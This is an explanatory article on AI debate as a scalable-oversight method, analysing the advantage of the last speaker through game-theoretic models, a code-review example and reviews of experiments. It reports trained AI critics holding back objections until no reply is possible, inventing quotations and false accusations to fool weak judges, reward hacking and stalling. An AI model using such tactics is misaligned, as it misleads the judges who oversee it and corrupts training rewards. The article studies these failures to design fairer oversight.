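# Debate rules that remove the advantage of the last speaker in AI debate

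## How AI debate works and what the last speaker gains

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work is too hard for a person to check directly. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue opposing sides of a question. A judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the debate and picks the side that seems right. The winner gets a reward, and the loser loses the same amount. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, which means supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

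Nobody answers the final speech in a debate, so the last speaker is more likely to win, regardless of the merits. This is the final-rebuttal advantage, which many papers call last-mover advantage.

Researchers have not yet settled whether debate helps judges. The usual measure is judge accuracy, the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that reading a debate raised the accuracy of human judges on little-known scientific topics from 41.3% to 57.6%. Weaker AI models acting as judges showed no comparable gain in most settings, and some became less accurate.

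### The 2018 proposal

Three OpenAI researchers introduced AI debate as a game in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Two debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning, and the game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss.

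The case for the game rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a debater that lies will tend to lose to one that exposes the lie. Irving and colleagues hoped that both debaters would then tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. They treated the claim as an empirical one that might hold for some questions and judges but not others.

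Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement reverses the verdict, so a judge who stopped the debate as soon as they felt sure would have stopped too early. Irving and colleagues have the debate continue until one debater resigns because they see no further statement that could change the judge's mind.

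A short debate can settle a very large question. For example, Alice claims to know how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits that half, Bob names the part with the wrong count, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to test whether that number is prime.

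The argument holds only if the debate reaches a statement that the judge can assess correctly without help. A fixed limit on turns can end the debate before then. In the vacation debate, with a limit of three statements, Alice would have won by raising a passport problem that Bob could have solved in one sentence. Irving and colleagues wrote that the model is not working if each new statement still changes the judge's mind at the end, and they warned that the order of play could give one player a significant advantage.

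### Turns, rounds and formats

A turn is one speech by one debater, and a round is one turn from each side. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used three rounds by default and distinguished two formats. In sequential debate, the debaters alternate, and the second speaker in each round sees the first speaker's speech before writing. In simultaneous debate, both debaters see only the speeches from earlier rounds before writing. Carro and colleagues chose simultaneous debate because earlier evidence suggested that sequential debate can bias the judge towards the second speaker.

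In proposer-critic debate, one debater offers a solution, the other criticises it, and the judge decides whether the solution is right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a version on programming and logic tasks where the critic may agree with the proposer. In other versions, the critic earns a reward only if the judge rejects the solution.

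### A debate about a piece of code

Suppose a program takes a list of room bookings and merges those that overlap. The debate is about whether the program works for every list, which it does. The judge can follow an argument and look up a line that a debater points to, but cannot understand the whole program. The proposer and the critic take turns, giving two speeches each.

The proposer explains that the program sorts the bookings by start time and goes through them once, joining a booking to the current block if it starts before that block ends. The critic objects that a short booking inside a long one will cut the long one short, so 9:00 to 12:00 followed by 10:00 to 11:00 would come out as 9:00 to 11:00. The proposer answers that line 14 keeps the later of the two end times. The judge checks line 14 and agrees.

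In the last speech, the critic drops this objection and raises another. It claims that the sort on line 6 compares the times as text, which would put "10:00" before "9:00" and make the program process the bookings in the wrong order. The judge finds a sort on line 6, recalls that computers do order text that way, and rules that the program is wrong.

The critic's claim is false, because line 3 converts every time into minutes after midnight before the sort begins. The proposer could have pointed this out in one sentence but had no turn left.

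### Four sources of the advantage

The most obvious source of the last speaker's advantage is that no one can reply. If the critic had brought up text order in its first speech, the proposer would have refuted the objection by citing line 3. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a game-theoretic analysis, argues more generally that a debater who is certain no one will respond can get away with much bolder claims. This would not work on a judge who checked every claim, but not all judges do. Elasky and colleagues found that in two of their five pairings of debater and judge, the judge verified far less once a critic had joined the debate, and took the critic's disagreement as testimony.

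A false claim can succeed even when the honest side has a turn to reply. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes obfuscated arguments, which are chains of reasoning so long and tangled that the honest side has no short rebuttal. Rules about the last speech do not address this problem.

The last speaker also gains from tailoring its speech to what the opponent has said. The critic wrote its last speech after reading both of the proposer's speeches, saw that neither mentioned how the program stores times, and attacked there. A toy version isolates this effect. Each side gives one speech with room for one point. The proposer explains line 3 or line 14, the critic attacks one of the same two lines, and the judge sides with the proposer only if the explanation covers the attack. Here *p*(*x*, *y*) denotes the proposer's chance of winning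 with explanation *x* against attack *y*.

- If the critic speaks second, it attacks whichever line the proposer left out. The proposer's best result is max over *x* of min over *y* of *p*(*x*, *y*), which is 0.
- If the proposer speaks second, it explains whichever line the critic attacked. Its result is min over *y* of max over *x* of *p*(*x*, *y*), which is 1.
- If they write at the same time, each does best to choose at random, and the proposer wins half the time.

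The program is equally correct in all three cases. In the simultaneous case, neither debater can answer the other, so the critic's chance of winning falls from 100% to 50% only because it can't see the proposer's speech.

These two sources give debaters an incentive to withhold an argument until the last turn, when the opponent cannot answer it. A critic that had thought of the text-order claim at the start would still have done better to withhold it. Debaters also have reason to withhold true arguments, since a clever but misleading rebuttal can weaken them. The judge may therefore hear the last speaker's strongest point untested. Withholding helps only if the debater knows which turn is the last. A related tactic is stalling. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of debates between people at OpenAI in 2019, describes a dishonest debater who stalled by pretending not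 to understand an awkward question.

The remaining source of the last speaker's advantage is recency. A judge may give the latest text more weight simply because it is the latest. This is one form of position bias, a judge's tendency to favour a speech or answer because of where it stands. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, favoured the side that concluded the debate. The bias can also run the other way. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges picked the true side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This preference for the earliest speech, called primacy, can hide the last speaker's advantage. Some judges favour a label rather than a time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), AI judges chose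 answer A over answer B even after the experimenters had swapped the arguments.

Some formats always give the last speech to the same role, so the advantage of speaking last doesn't average out over many debates. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate as a training method, compares two such formats. In the first, a proposal is followed by a critique, and the critic's last word pushes verdicts towards rejecting solutions. The second adds a rebuttal, so the proposer speaks last and the advantage pushes verdicts towards acceptance.

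### Why the advantage matters more in training

The last speaker's advantage can cause one wrong verdict in a single debate, but Irving and colleagues proposed debate chiefly as a way to train models. In self-play training, a model debates against itself, the judge's verdict serves as the reward, and reinforcement learning makes the winning speeches more likely. If false claims in the last turn win, the model learns to make them, even if nobody asked it to deceive. After training, users need only the model's opening answer and can get it without running the debate, so the answers they receive depend on which ones the verdicts rewarded.

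Those rewards can also weaken the proposer's incentive to write correct programs. Suppose the critic wins a share *c* of debates about wrong programs and a share *b* of debates about correct ones. The proposer then wins 1 − *c* of the time with a wrong program and 1 − *b* with a correct one, so writing a correct program raises its chance of winning by *c* − *b*. As the critic gets better at using late claims to win debates about correct programs, *b* rises towards *c* and this gain shrinks towards zero.

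In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained one model to play both a generator, which solves mathematics problems, and a critic, with a weaker model as judge. The critic's reward was one minus the generator's. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did, even when it was instructed to confirm correct solutions.

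When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic, who spoke last, came to rely on what they call "audacious bluffs". It made up quotations and falsely accused the generator of misreading the problem. Giving the generator a rebuttal kept the weak judge's verdicts closer to the truth and made the solutions more accurate. This only partly fits the idea that the lack of a reply was causing harm, because the critic behaved much the same when a rebuttal followed. The generator, now speaking last, began using capital letters and making accusations. With the stronger judge, preliminary runs showed no benefit from the rebuttal.

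Kenton, Janzer and colleagues compared debate training with rewarding the generator based on the judge's opinion of the solution alone. They found that debate reduced reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's errors instead of doing the task. To get this result, they had to limit the length of critiques, because in early runs without a limit the critic won almost every debate by being verbose.

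Results from models not trained to win debates are a poor guide to the last speaker's advantage, because those models have had little opportunity to learn to hold back arguments until their opponent can't reply. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found no significant difference between sequential and simultaneous turns and concluded that the asymmetry between speakers was unimportant, but they only prompted their debaters and didn't train them to win.

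### Five kinds of rule

Researchers have two broad options: change who can answer whom, or change what a debater gains by waiting. The rules fall into five kinds.

- Simultaneous turns, which Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018, remove tailoring, because neither debater sees the other's speech from the same round.
- Randomised or symmetric order draws lots for the last speech, or runs the debate twice with the places swapped, so that neither the fixed roles nor the judge's recency favours the same side every time.
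- A ban on new claims in the last speech (assertions or evidence that neither answer the opponent's latest speech nor appeared earlier) is a remedy for withholding.
- An ending chosen by the judge, as in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), also works against withholding, since a debater that does not know which speech will be its last takes a risk by saving anything for it.
- Debate until one side concedes or declines to reply deals with the missing reply itself, because a debater with an answer always gets a turn to give it.

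## How large the advantage is, and how it is measured

The most direct way to measure the last speaker's advantage is to hold the same debate in both speaking orders and compare the results. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* works out the result of this comparison for perfect debaters in a simplified model called feature debate. Experiments with real debaters use rougher measures, such as how often the second speaker wins, and their results differ in the direction of the effect as well as its size.

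### A model with exact payoffs

In a feature debate, the world is a long list of facts, and the question asks for a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a claim is true. Both debaters know all the facts. The judge starts knowing none of them but has the right probabilities for each. A debate with *N* rounds goes as follows.

1. Each debater announces an answer without seeing the other's. Call the answers *a*₁ and *a*₂.
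2. A random draw decides who argues first.
3. The debaters take turns revealing one fact at a time, until each has revealed *N* facts.
4. The judge updates on these facts and settles on a final estimate, *e*.
5. Debater 1 receives |*e* − *a*₂| − |*e* − *a*₁|, and debater 2 receives the same amount with the opposite sign.

A debater does well when the judge's final estimate is close to its own answer and far from its opponent's. If the answers differ, the debater with the higher answer tries to raise the estimate and the other tries to lower it.

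This model assumes that debaters don't lie, because the opponent could point out a lie and the judge could check it. It also assumes that the judge doesn't favour recent speeches. The judge's only mistake is to treat the facts as if nobody had picked them to persuade. The last speaker's advantage in this model therefore comes only from choosing a fact after the opponent has run out of turns, and not from recency or bluffing.

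Suppose we want the probability that the total in a company's accounts is wrong. Two entries each have a 10% chance of being wrong. Their errors would be equal in size and opposite in direction, so the total is wrong only if exactly one entry is wrong. In fact both entries are wrong, so the errors cancel and the true answer is 0.

Each debater has one speech. Before hearing either, the judge puts the chance of a wrong total at 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The judge raises this to 0.9 after learning that one entry is wrong, because the other is probably correct, and lowers it to 0 after learning that both are wrong.

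- If the debater who wants a high estimate speaks last, it reveals one wrong entry. Nobody is left to reveal the other, and the judge ends at 0.9.
- If that debater speaks first, revealing a wrong entry would let its opponent reveal the other one and bring the estimate down to 0. It does better to state something irrelevant. Its opponent then does the same, and the judge stays at 0.18.

The general versions of these two numbers are

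*L* = max min … max min *e*, and *H* = min max … min max *e*,

where each max or min stands for one debater's choice of a fact, in the order in which they speak. *L* is the judge's final estimate when the debater who wants a low number speaks last, and *H* is the estimate when the debater who wants a high number does. *L* can never be greater than *H*, so speaking last never hurts. In the accounts example, *L* is 0.18 and *H* is 0.9.

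The analysis proves that the optimal answers are exactly those between *L* and *H*. It follows (Corollary 11) that if both debaters answer within this range, the one who argues second has an expected payoff of |*a*₁ − *a*₂|, the distance between their answers.

If the debaters answer 0.3 and 0.8, whoever argues second gains 0.5. When the debater who answered 0.8 argues second, the judge ends at 0.9, and that debater receives |0.9 − 0.3| − |0.9 − 0.8| = 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. When the debater who answered 0.3 argues second, the judge ends at 0.18, and that debater receives |0.18 − 0.8| − |0.18 − 0.3| = 0.62 − 0.12 = 0.5. The most the order can be worth here is 0.72, when the answers are at the two ends of the range.

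The true answer, 0, lies outside the range, and a debater who gives it loses. Against an opponent who answers 0.18, that debater loses 0.18 whether it speaks first or last. The rules reward a debater for predicting the judge's conclusion, and one speech each is too little for the judge to reach the truth.

### Reversing the order as a test

This result suggests a test for debates where nobody knows the true answer. If swapping the speaking order changes the payoffs a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth.

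Optimal debaters may give any answer between *L* and *H*, so any of those answers may win. At least one end of that range must be (*H* − *L*)/2 or more from the truth, which is 0.36 in the accounts example. The largest possible error is that small only when the truth is exactly in the middle. In this example the truth is 0, so the winning answer can be off by as much as 0.9.

A second round removes the advantage of speaking last. The debater who wants a low estimate has two speeches and can reveal both wrong entries, whoever speaks first, so *L* and *H* are both 0 and the true answer wins. The same holds for any question that depends on no more facts than there are rounds. If the question depends on even one more fact, the winning answer can be as wrong as the scale allows.

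*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* doesn't treat the unfairness to the first speaker as a serious worry in itself, since a designer can easily randomise the order or make the turns simultaneous. Measuring it is still useful as a warning sign. In the accounts example, randomising the order would give both debaters an equal chance of the better position, but the judge would still end at 0.18 or 0.9, depending on which order was drawn.

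A debate can produce a badly wrong verdict even when the speaking order makes no difference, so the absence of an order effect doesn't show that the verdict is right. Suppose a program is correct only if all ten of its functions are, and the judge initially gives each function an even chance of being correct. All ten are in fact correct. In three rounds, the debater defending the program can show that three of them work, while its opponent talks about something irrelevant. Seven functions remain unchecked, so the judge puts the chance that the program is correct at 1 in 2⁷, or less than 1%. Swapping the speakers doesn't change this estimate, so the test would not detect that the verdict is almost completely wrong.

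Speaking order also has no effect when the facts are independent pros and cons, as they roughly are when someone is choosing a car. Each debater presents its strongest facts, which don't depend on what the opponent has said. The judge can still be misled if one side has much more good evidence left when time runs out.

### From payoffs to win rates

In most experiments, the judge picks a winner instead of giving an estimate, so the advantage has to be read from win rates. Let *a* be the share of debates that the true side wins when it speaks last, and *b* the share it wins when it speaks first. If the true side speaks last in half of the debates, then

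judge accuracy = (*a* + *b*)/2, and

the second speaker's share of wins = 1/2 + (*a* − *b*)/2.

Accuracy depends on the sum of *a* and *b*, and the second speaker's share of wins depends on their difference, so you can't calculate one from the other. If *a* is 90% and *b* is 50%, the second speaker wins 70% of debates and the judge is right 70% of the time. If *a* is 70% and *b* is 30%, the second speaker still wins 70% of debates, but the judge is right 50% of the time, no better than chance.

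A strong enough order effect limits accuracy. Since *a* can't exceed 100%, accuracy can't exceed 150% minus the share of debates the second speaker wins. A judge who picks the second speaker 70% of the time can be right at most 80% of the time, however good the debaters are.

### Prompted debaters on moral questions

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) measured the second speaker's advantage directly. The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the judge was a weaker Anthropic model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The debates covered 145 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should ignore a struggling student's cheating. Each debater gave three speeches of about 200 words.

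The four models form six pairs. Each pair debated every question twice, with a different model opening each time, which gives 290 sequential debates per pair. If speaking order didn't matter, the second speaker would win about 145 of them. In five of the six pairs, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain.

The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. In that pairing, o3 won 76% of the sequential debates, so the difference in skill may have reduced the effect of speaking order.

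With 290 debates, even a fairly small bias can produce a statistically significant result. By the usual standard, 163 wins (56%) would be enough. The test therefore gives strong evidence that the judge didn't treat the two positions equally, but significance alone doesn't show whether the bias was slight or large.

The questions have no agreed answers, so judge accuracy can't be calculated. The experiment can show bias towards the second speaker, but not that this bias led to wrong verdicts. The result is also compatible with that of Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, who found no significant difference between sequential and simultaneous debate, because if speaking last helps the true and false sides equally, *a* rises, *b* falls by the same amount, and accuracy doesn't change.

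Another possible explanation has nothing to do with the last word. Before each sequential debate, Carro and colleagues asked the model that would speak first to choose a side, and gave the other side to its opponent. They also gave the debaters a description of the judge's character, which was designed to clash with the first speaker's own views. For example, they told a model that put duty above revenge that the judge was vindictive. The models often chose the side they expected this judge to like, but the actual judge had no such character and had instructions to be objective.

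First speakers may therefore have often picked the side that the real judge found less convincing. On average, the judge chose the same side in 86% of the 12 sequential debates on a question, regardless of which models were arguing. Swapping which model opens the debate doesn't fix this, because if both models would choose the same side, that side goes first in both debates.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the order has no effect, the judge picks its preferred side 86% of the time, and first speakers choose the other side on 60% of questions. The second speaker then wins 0.6 × 0.86 + 0.4 × 0.14, or 57% of debates, which is about 166 out of 290 and enough to look like a significant advantage for speaking last. The 60% is invented, and both causes may well contribute to the real effect. A cleaner experiment would have each side of each question speak first in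 half of the debates.

Withholding probably explains little of the result, because nobody had trained these models to win debates and the published prompts for later speeches don't indicate which one is the last.

### Critics that learned to wait

Withholding did appear when researchers trained models by self-play in 2026 on difficult problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics questions. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba. The judge was the same model in some runs and Meta's much weaker Llama 3.1 8B in others.

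The runs used proposer-critic debate in two formats. In the two-turn format, the proposer gave a solution and the critic attacked it. In the four-turn format, the proposer then gave a rebuttal and the critic replied. The critic spoke last in both formats and was rewarded when the judge rejected the solution.

In the four-turn format, the critic learned to withhold its objections until its last speech, although no one had instructed it to. In its first speech it said the solution seemed correct, which left the proposer nothing to rebut. It then attacked the solution in its last speech, in harsh and emotive language, and the weak judge usually sided with the critic.

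Mathematics problems have known answers, so the researchers could also check whether the verdicts were correct. After about 50 training steps, the weak judge's agreement with the truth fell sharply, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. With Qwen as the judge, the decline was slower and less severe.

The proposer's solutions still kept getting more accurate, although it was losing most of its debates even when it was right. This is probably because training compared each solution with other attempts at the same problem, in groups of eight, and rewarded those that scored above the group's average. Suppose the judge rejects 95% of wrong solutions and 80% of correct ones. A correct solution then wins 20% of the time and a wrong one 5%, so the proposer still learns to prefer correct solutions. In the notation used earlier, *c* − *b* has shrunk to 0.15 but is still above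 zero. If the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected everything, all eight attempts would score the same and the proposer would learn nothing.

The rate at which the judge rejects correct solutions and the accuracy of the solutions measure different things. Accuracy matters more if developers use debate only to train the proposer. But if they also rely on the verdicts, for example to decide which programs are safe to run, a judge who rejects most correct solutions is close to useless.

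The runs are weak evidence about how much of this came from speaking last. The main results come from a single random seed, meaning one run of each set-up, and reinforcement learning can turn out quite differently between runs. The critic also became harsh in the two-turn format, where it had only one speech and so couldn't agree first and attack later. That harshness could come from having the last word, or from a reward that gives the critic nothing for admitting that a solution is right. The reward is probably a large part of the cause, since the critic trained by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues behaved much the same when the proposer spoke last. It is harder to explain by the reward why the critic agreed first and then attacked, since that tactic depends on the proposer having no reply.

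### Judges who favoured the first speaker

The strongest evidence in the other direction comes from human judges. For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, researchers at Brown University had AI models write debates about four short detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each side spoke three times, first to describe the events, then to make its case, and finally to rebut the other side. Each judge, who had not read the story, read one debate and chose the side they believed.

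The researchers rewrote most of the debates to include tactics such as jargon or needless length, but 72 people judged unaltered ones. They were right 75% of the time when the true side spoke first and 32% of the time when it spoke second. Overall, they chose the first speaker 71% of the time. If order alone caused this, it would be a large first-speaker advantage.

Each story was judged with the speakers in only one order. The side accusing the real culprit spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. The 75% and 32% figures therefore come from different pairs of stories, and the gap between them may not be due to speaking order alone.

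The stories did vary in difficulty. The researchers analysed the written reasons of 242 judges, including many who had read the altered debates. Accuracy among these judges was 72% and 66% on the two stories in which the true side spoke first, and 51% and 29% on the other two. An accuracy of 29% is well below what guessing would give. The speaking order may have misled most judges of that story, or the innocent suspect may have looked guilty, since the researchers had deliberately chosen innocent suspects whom many readers of the original stories had believed to be guilty.

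The reported significance level, below 0.001, is calculated as if each judge were a separate piece of evidence about order, but there are only four pieces of evidence, one per story. If order had no effect and the stories simply differed in difficulty, there would be a one-in-six chance that the two easiest were both in the group where the true side spoke first, which is far too high to rule out that explanation.

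The debates also gave the last speaker few of its usual advantages. Rebuttals could not introduce new evidence, and the models wrote them in response to a fixed outline of the opponent's case rather than its actual words. The last speaker therefore could not save a surprise for the end or exploit a gap in what the opponent had said. The result is best read as evidence about how judges respond to speaking order when debaters can't make much use of it, and it doesn't show that speaking last would be a handicap in an open debate.

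Unlike the human judges, AI judges leaned toward the second speaker on the same texts. Before the human study, the researchers gave the four unaltered debates to six AI models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models chose the second speaker in 15 of 24 verdicts. They were right in 5 of 12 verdicts when the true side spoke first and in 8 of 12 when it spoke second. With so few verdicts, chance could explain the difference. Still, the humans and the models read the same debates in the same order, so a preference for the first speaker in human judges does not guarantee one in AI judges.

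### When people favour the first or last speech

In an experiment reported in *Recency and Primacy in Persuasion as a Function of the Timing of Speeches and Measurements*, Miller and Campbell (1959) found that the same material can produce either a primacy or a recency effect, depending on when people hear it and when they decide.

One experiment used material from a trial over a claim for damages, with each side's case in a single block. Participants received the two blocks either one after the other or a week apart, and gave their opinion either immediately after the second block or a week later.

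| Time between the two sides | Time before the judgement | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | No clear effect |
| None | One week | Primacy |
| One week | None | Recency |
| One week | One week | No clear effect |

Miller and Campbell explained this pattern by the way people forget, quickly at first and then more slowly. If people hear the two sides a week apart and decide right after the second, they have forgotten more of the first side, so the second has the advantage. If they hear both sides back to back and decide a week later, they have forgotten both to a similar degree. Any lasting benefit from being heard first can then give the first side the advantage.

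The judges of the detective debates read everything in one sitting and decided straight away, the timing in the table's top row. Forgetting therefore doesn't explain why they would strongly favour the first speaker. If the preference was real, framing is a more plausible cause. The first speech told the judge who was involved and what had happened, and later speeches had to fit that account or overturn it. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* also notes that anchoring and framing could give the first speaker the advantage in some real debates.

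An AI judge normally has the whole transcript available when it decides, so it doesn't forget early speeches as a person might over a week. Any position bias it has must have another cause, and developers have to measure that bias for each model they use as a judge. With human judges, developers can control when they read the debate and when they rule. A person who reads a long debate over several days and rules right after the last speech is judging under conditions close to those that produced the recency effect. That effect would add to whatever advantage the last speaker already gets from having no reply.

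## Simultaneous turns

Simultaneous turns stop debaters from tailoring their last speeches to each other, because each writes without seeing the other's speech from the same round.

### How a simultaneous round works

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues ran simultaneous debates as follows.

1. Both debaters receive the question, the answer each must defend, and the transcript so far.
2. Each writes a speech of up to 150 words without seeing what the other is writing.
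3. The software adds both speeches to the transcript together.
4. The debaters repeat this for each round, three by default.
5. The judge reads the whole transcript and picks an answer.

In a simultaneous turn, the software can run the debaters one after the other, as long as it hides the first speech until both speeches are ready.

The judge still has to read one speech before the other. In these debates, the speech by the debater called Alice always appeared above Bob's, so any bias the judge has towards early or late text remains.

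A debate can also alternate turns until the closing statements, which both sides write simultaneously. The researchers whose critic learned to save its objections for the end have suggested this. Each side can then reply promptly until the final round, but the two sides are still not quite equal. If the critic speaks second in the earlier rounds, the proposer still has the critic's last speech to answer in its closing statement, while the critic has already answered everything and can devote its whole statement to new points. In a fully simultaneous debate, each side has one speech to answer at that point.

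### What the rule removes and what it leaves

In the debate about the booking program, the critic made its false claim about text order after reading both of the proposer's speeches. With simultaneous turns, it would have read only one and would have had to guess whether the proposer was about to explain line 3, which converts the times into minutes. If the proposer had explained it, the judge would have seen the rebuttal right next to the false claim.

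But the proposer has no particular reason to explain line 3, since nobody has questioned it. It will probably use its last speech to answer the critic's earlier objection about short bookings. The false claim then goes unanswered, as it did before. Simultaneous turns make a late attack riskier, but they still don't let anyone reply to it.

Simultaneous turns also leave the proposer's last speech unanswered. A proposer with a wrong program can use that speech to deny the flaw or to invent a line that handles it. If a designer replaces a format in which the critic speaks last with simultaneous turns, the critic should win fewer debates about correct programs, but it may also win fewer debates about wrong ones. The proposer's incentive to write correct programs depends on the gap between those two rates, so the change strengthens the incentive only if the critic's win rate falls more on correct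 programs than on wrong ones.

When debaters speak simultaneously, both can benefit from withholding arguments until the last round. Suppose a debate has two rounds, and each debater has one strong argument that the opponent could rebut with probability *r* if given a turn to reply. An argument made in round one goes unrebutted with probability 1 − *r*, and an argument made in round two always goes unrebutted. Each debater therefore does better by waiting, whatever the other does. If both wait, round one is empty and neither argument gets a reply. In a sequential debate, only the last speaker can avoid rebuttal by waiting, because the opponent's last speech still gets a reply.

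The gain from waiting is *r*, so it is largest for arguments that a reply would refute. A debater with a sound argument that nobody can rebut loses nothing by making it early. A judge who distrusts late arguments would reduce the incentive to wait, but would also penalise honest debaters who think of a good point late.

### Replies that arrive a round late

In a sequential debate with *N* rounds, each speech can respond to the one immediately before it, so a line of argument can be 2*N* steps long. In a simultaneous debate, a speech can respond only to the previous round, so a line of argument can be at most *N* steps long.

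The number of steps matters because debate is supposed to narrow a dispute until the judge can check what remains. In the debate about counting primes, Alice splits a range of numbers and Bob names the half with the wrong count. Bob can't name a half until he has seen the split, so if they speak simultaneously, each step takes two rounds unless Alice splits both halves before she knows which one Bob will dispute.

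The debaters can also fail to address each other's latest arguments. In the booking debate, the proposer may spend its last speech defending line 14 just as the critic drops that objection and attacks the sort on line 6. The judge then reads two speeches about different lines, with no reply to either.

Irving and colleagues also warn that the simultaneous game "may be noisier or harder to learn". When debaters alternate and can see everything said so far, each has a best move that doesn't depend on guessing. When they move at the same time, the best strategy may be to choose at random, as in the earlier toy version with line 3 and line 14. The same program can then win one debate and lose the next by luck, so the rewards used in training partly reflect luck.

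### A model with five facts and two arguments

*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) calculates how much accuracy a listener can lose when neither debater can reply. The listener, who acts as the judge, must choose between two outcomes, one favoured by each debater. Each of five facts supports one outcome, and the correct outcome is the one that most of the facts support. Both debaters know all five facts and the listener knows none. Debaters can't lie and can reveal only facts that support their own side. The listener has time to hear only two facts in total.

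Before the debate, the listener adopts a rule that assigns an outcome to every possible pair of revealed facts. Each of the five facts has two possible values, so there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Glazer and Rubinstein found the fewest errors that any rule can make in each of three formats.

| Format | Fewest errors in 32 cases |
|---|---|
| One debater reveals two facts | 4 |
| Both debaters reveal one fact simultaneously | 5 |
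| One debater reveals a fact, then the other reveals one in reply | 3 |

With one speaker, a listener who accepted any two facts would make ten errors, because a debater with exactly two favourable facts would always win. The listener does better to put facts 1, 2 and 3 in one group and facts 4 and 5 in another, and ask for two facts from the same group. A debater with three favourable facts can always provide such a pair. A debater with two can do so in only four cases, which are the four errors.

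For simultaneous speeches, an optimal rule places the five facts in a circle. Debater 1 wins unless debater 2 reveals a fact next to the one debater 1 reveals. Suppose facts 1 and 2 favour debater 1 and the other three favour debater 2, so debater 2 ought to win. Debater 2 needs fact 5 to beat fact 1, and fact 3 to beat fact 2. It can't see which fact debater 1 is choosing, so it has to guess, and it wins only half the time. Ten of the 32 cases require a guess like this, so the rule makes five errors on average.

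If debater 2 replies after seeing which fact debater 1 revealed, the listener can use a different rule. When debater 1 reveals fact 1, debater 2 wins only by revealing fact 2. When debater 1 reveals fact 3, debater 2 wins only by revealing fact 4. Each of the other facts has two winning replies. The listener can now also learn from debater 2's choice of reply. If debater 2 answers fact 1 with anything except fact 2, the listener can infer that fact 2 favours debater 1.

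This rule also holds the last speaker to a higher standard. Debater 2 wins with 8 of the 20 possible pairs of facts, compared with 10 under the simultaneous rule. The listener offsets the advantage of speaking last by demanding a more specific reply, and still gets the information that a reply provides.

The benefit of sequential turns depends on the listener following a finely tuned rule. Glazer and Rubinstein doubted that people would use such an arbitrary rule, and considered one that is easy to describe. If the facts concern five cities, two of them in the Far East, the listener could require debater 2 to answer a Far Eastern city with the other Far Eastern city, and any other city with another city outside the region. That rule produces seven errors, more than the best simultaneous rule. Judges in AI debates don't follow a finely tuned rule either, so the model doesn't show that sequential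 turns would help them.

The effect of a reply is clearer in a variation with looser restrictions. Debater 1 names three facts that it says favour its side, and debater 2 wins only if it shows that one of them favours debater 2. This procedure never gives the wrong result. If debater 1 has three favourable facts, it names them and can't lose. Otherwise, at least one of its claims is false, and debater 2 exposes it.

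This resembles proposer-critic debate, and it works only because debater 2 sees the list before replying. If both had to move simultaneously under the same rule, a debater 1 with two favourable facts would name those two and add one of the other three at random. Debater 2 would have to guess which one was added, and would be right a third of the time. Across all 32 cases, the expected number of errors would rise from 0 to about 9.6.

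### One simultaneous exchange and two alternating speeches

Complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are to solve, gives another way to compare the formats. Irving and colleagues replaced the judge with a fast algorithm *H* and asked which yes-or-no questions a debate between perfect debaters could settle.

Suppose Alice argues for "yes" with a speech *x*, and Bob then argues for "no" with a speech *y*. The judge outputs 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Alice wins if she has a speech that beats every reply:

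∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

where *q* is the question, ∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for every". The questions that two alternating speeches can settle in this way form a class called Σ₂P. When the correct answer is "no", Bob needs a winning reply to each speech Alice might make, but he can use a different reply each time.

In a simultaneous exchange, Bob can't tailor his speech to Alice's. To be sure of winning, the side that is right needs a single speech that beats anything the opponent could say.

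- If the answer is "yes", some *x* gives *H* = 1 for every *y*.
- If the answer is "no", some *y* gives *H* = 0 for every *x*.

Questions that meet these conditions form the class S₂P. Two alternating speeches can settle all of them, but nobody has shown that one simultaneous exchange can settle everything that two alternating speeches can. The toy debate about line 3 and line 14 does not meet the conditions because neither side has a speech that wins against both of the opponent's options.

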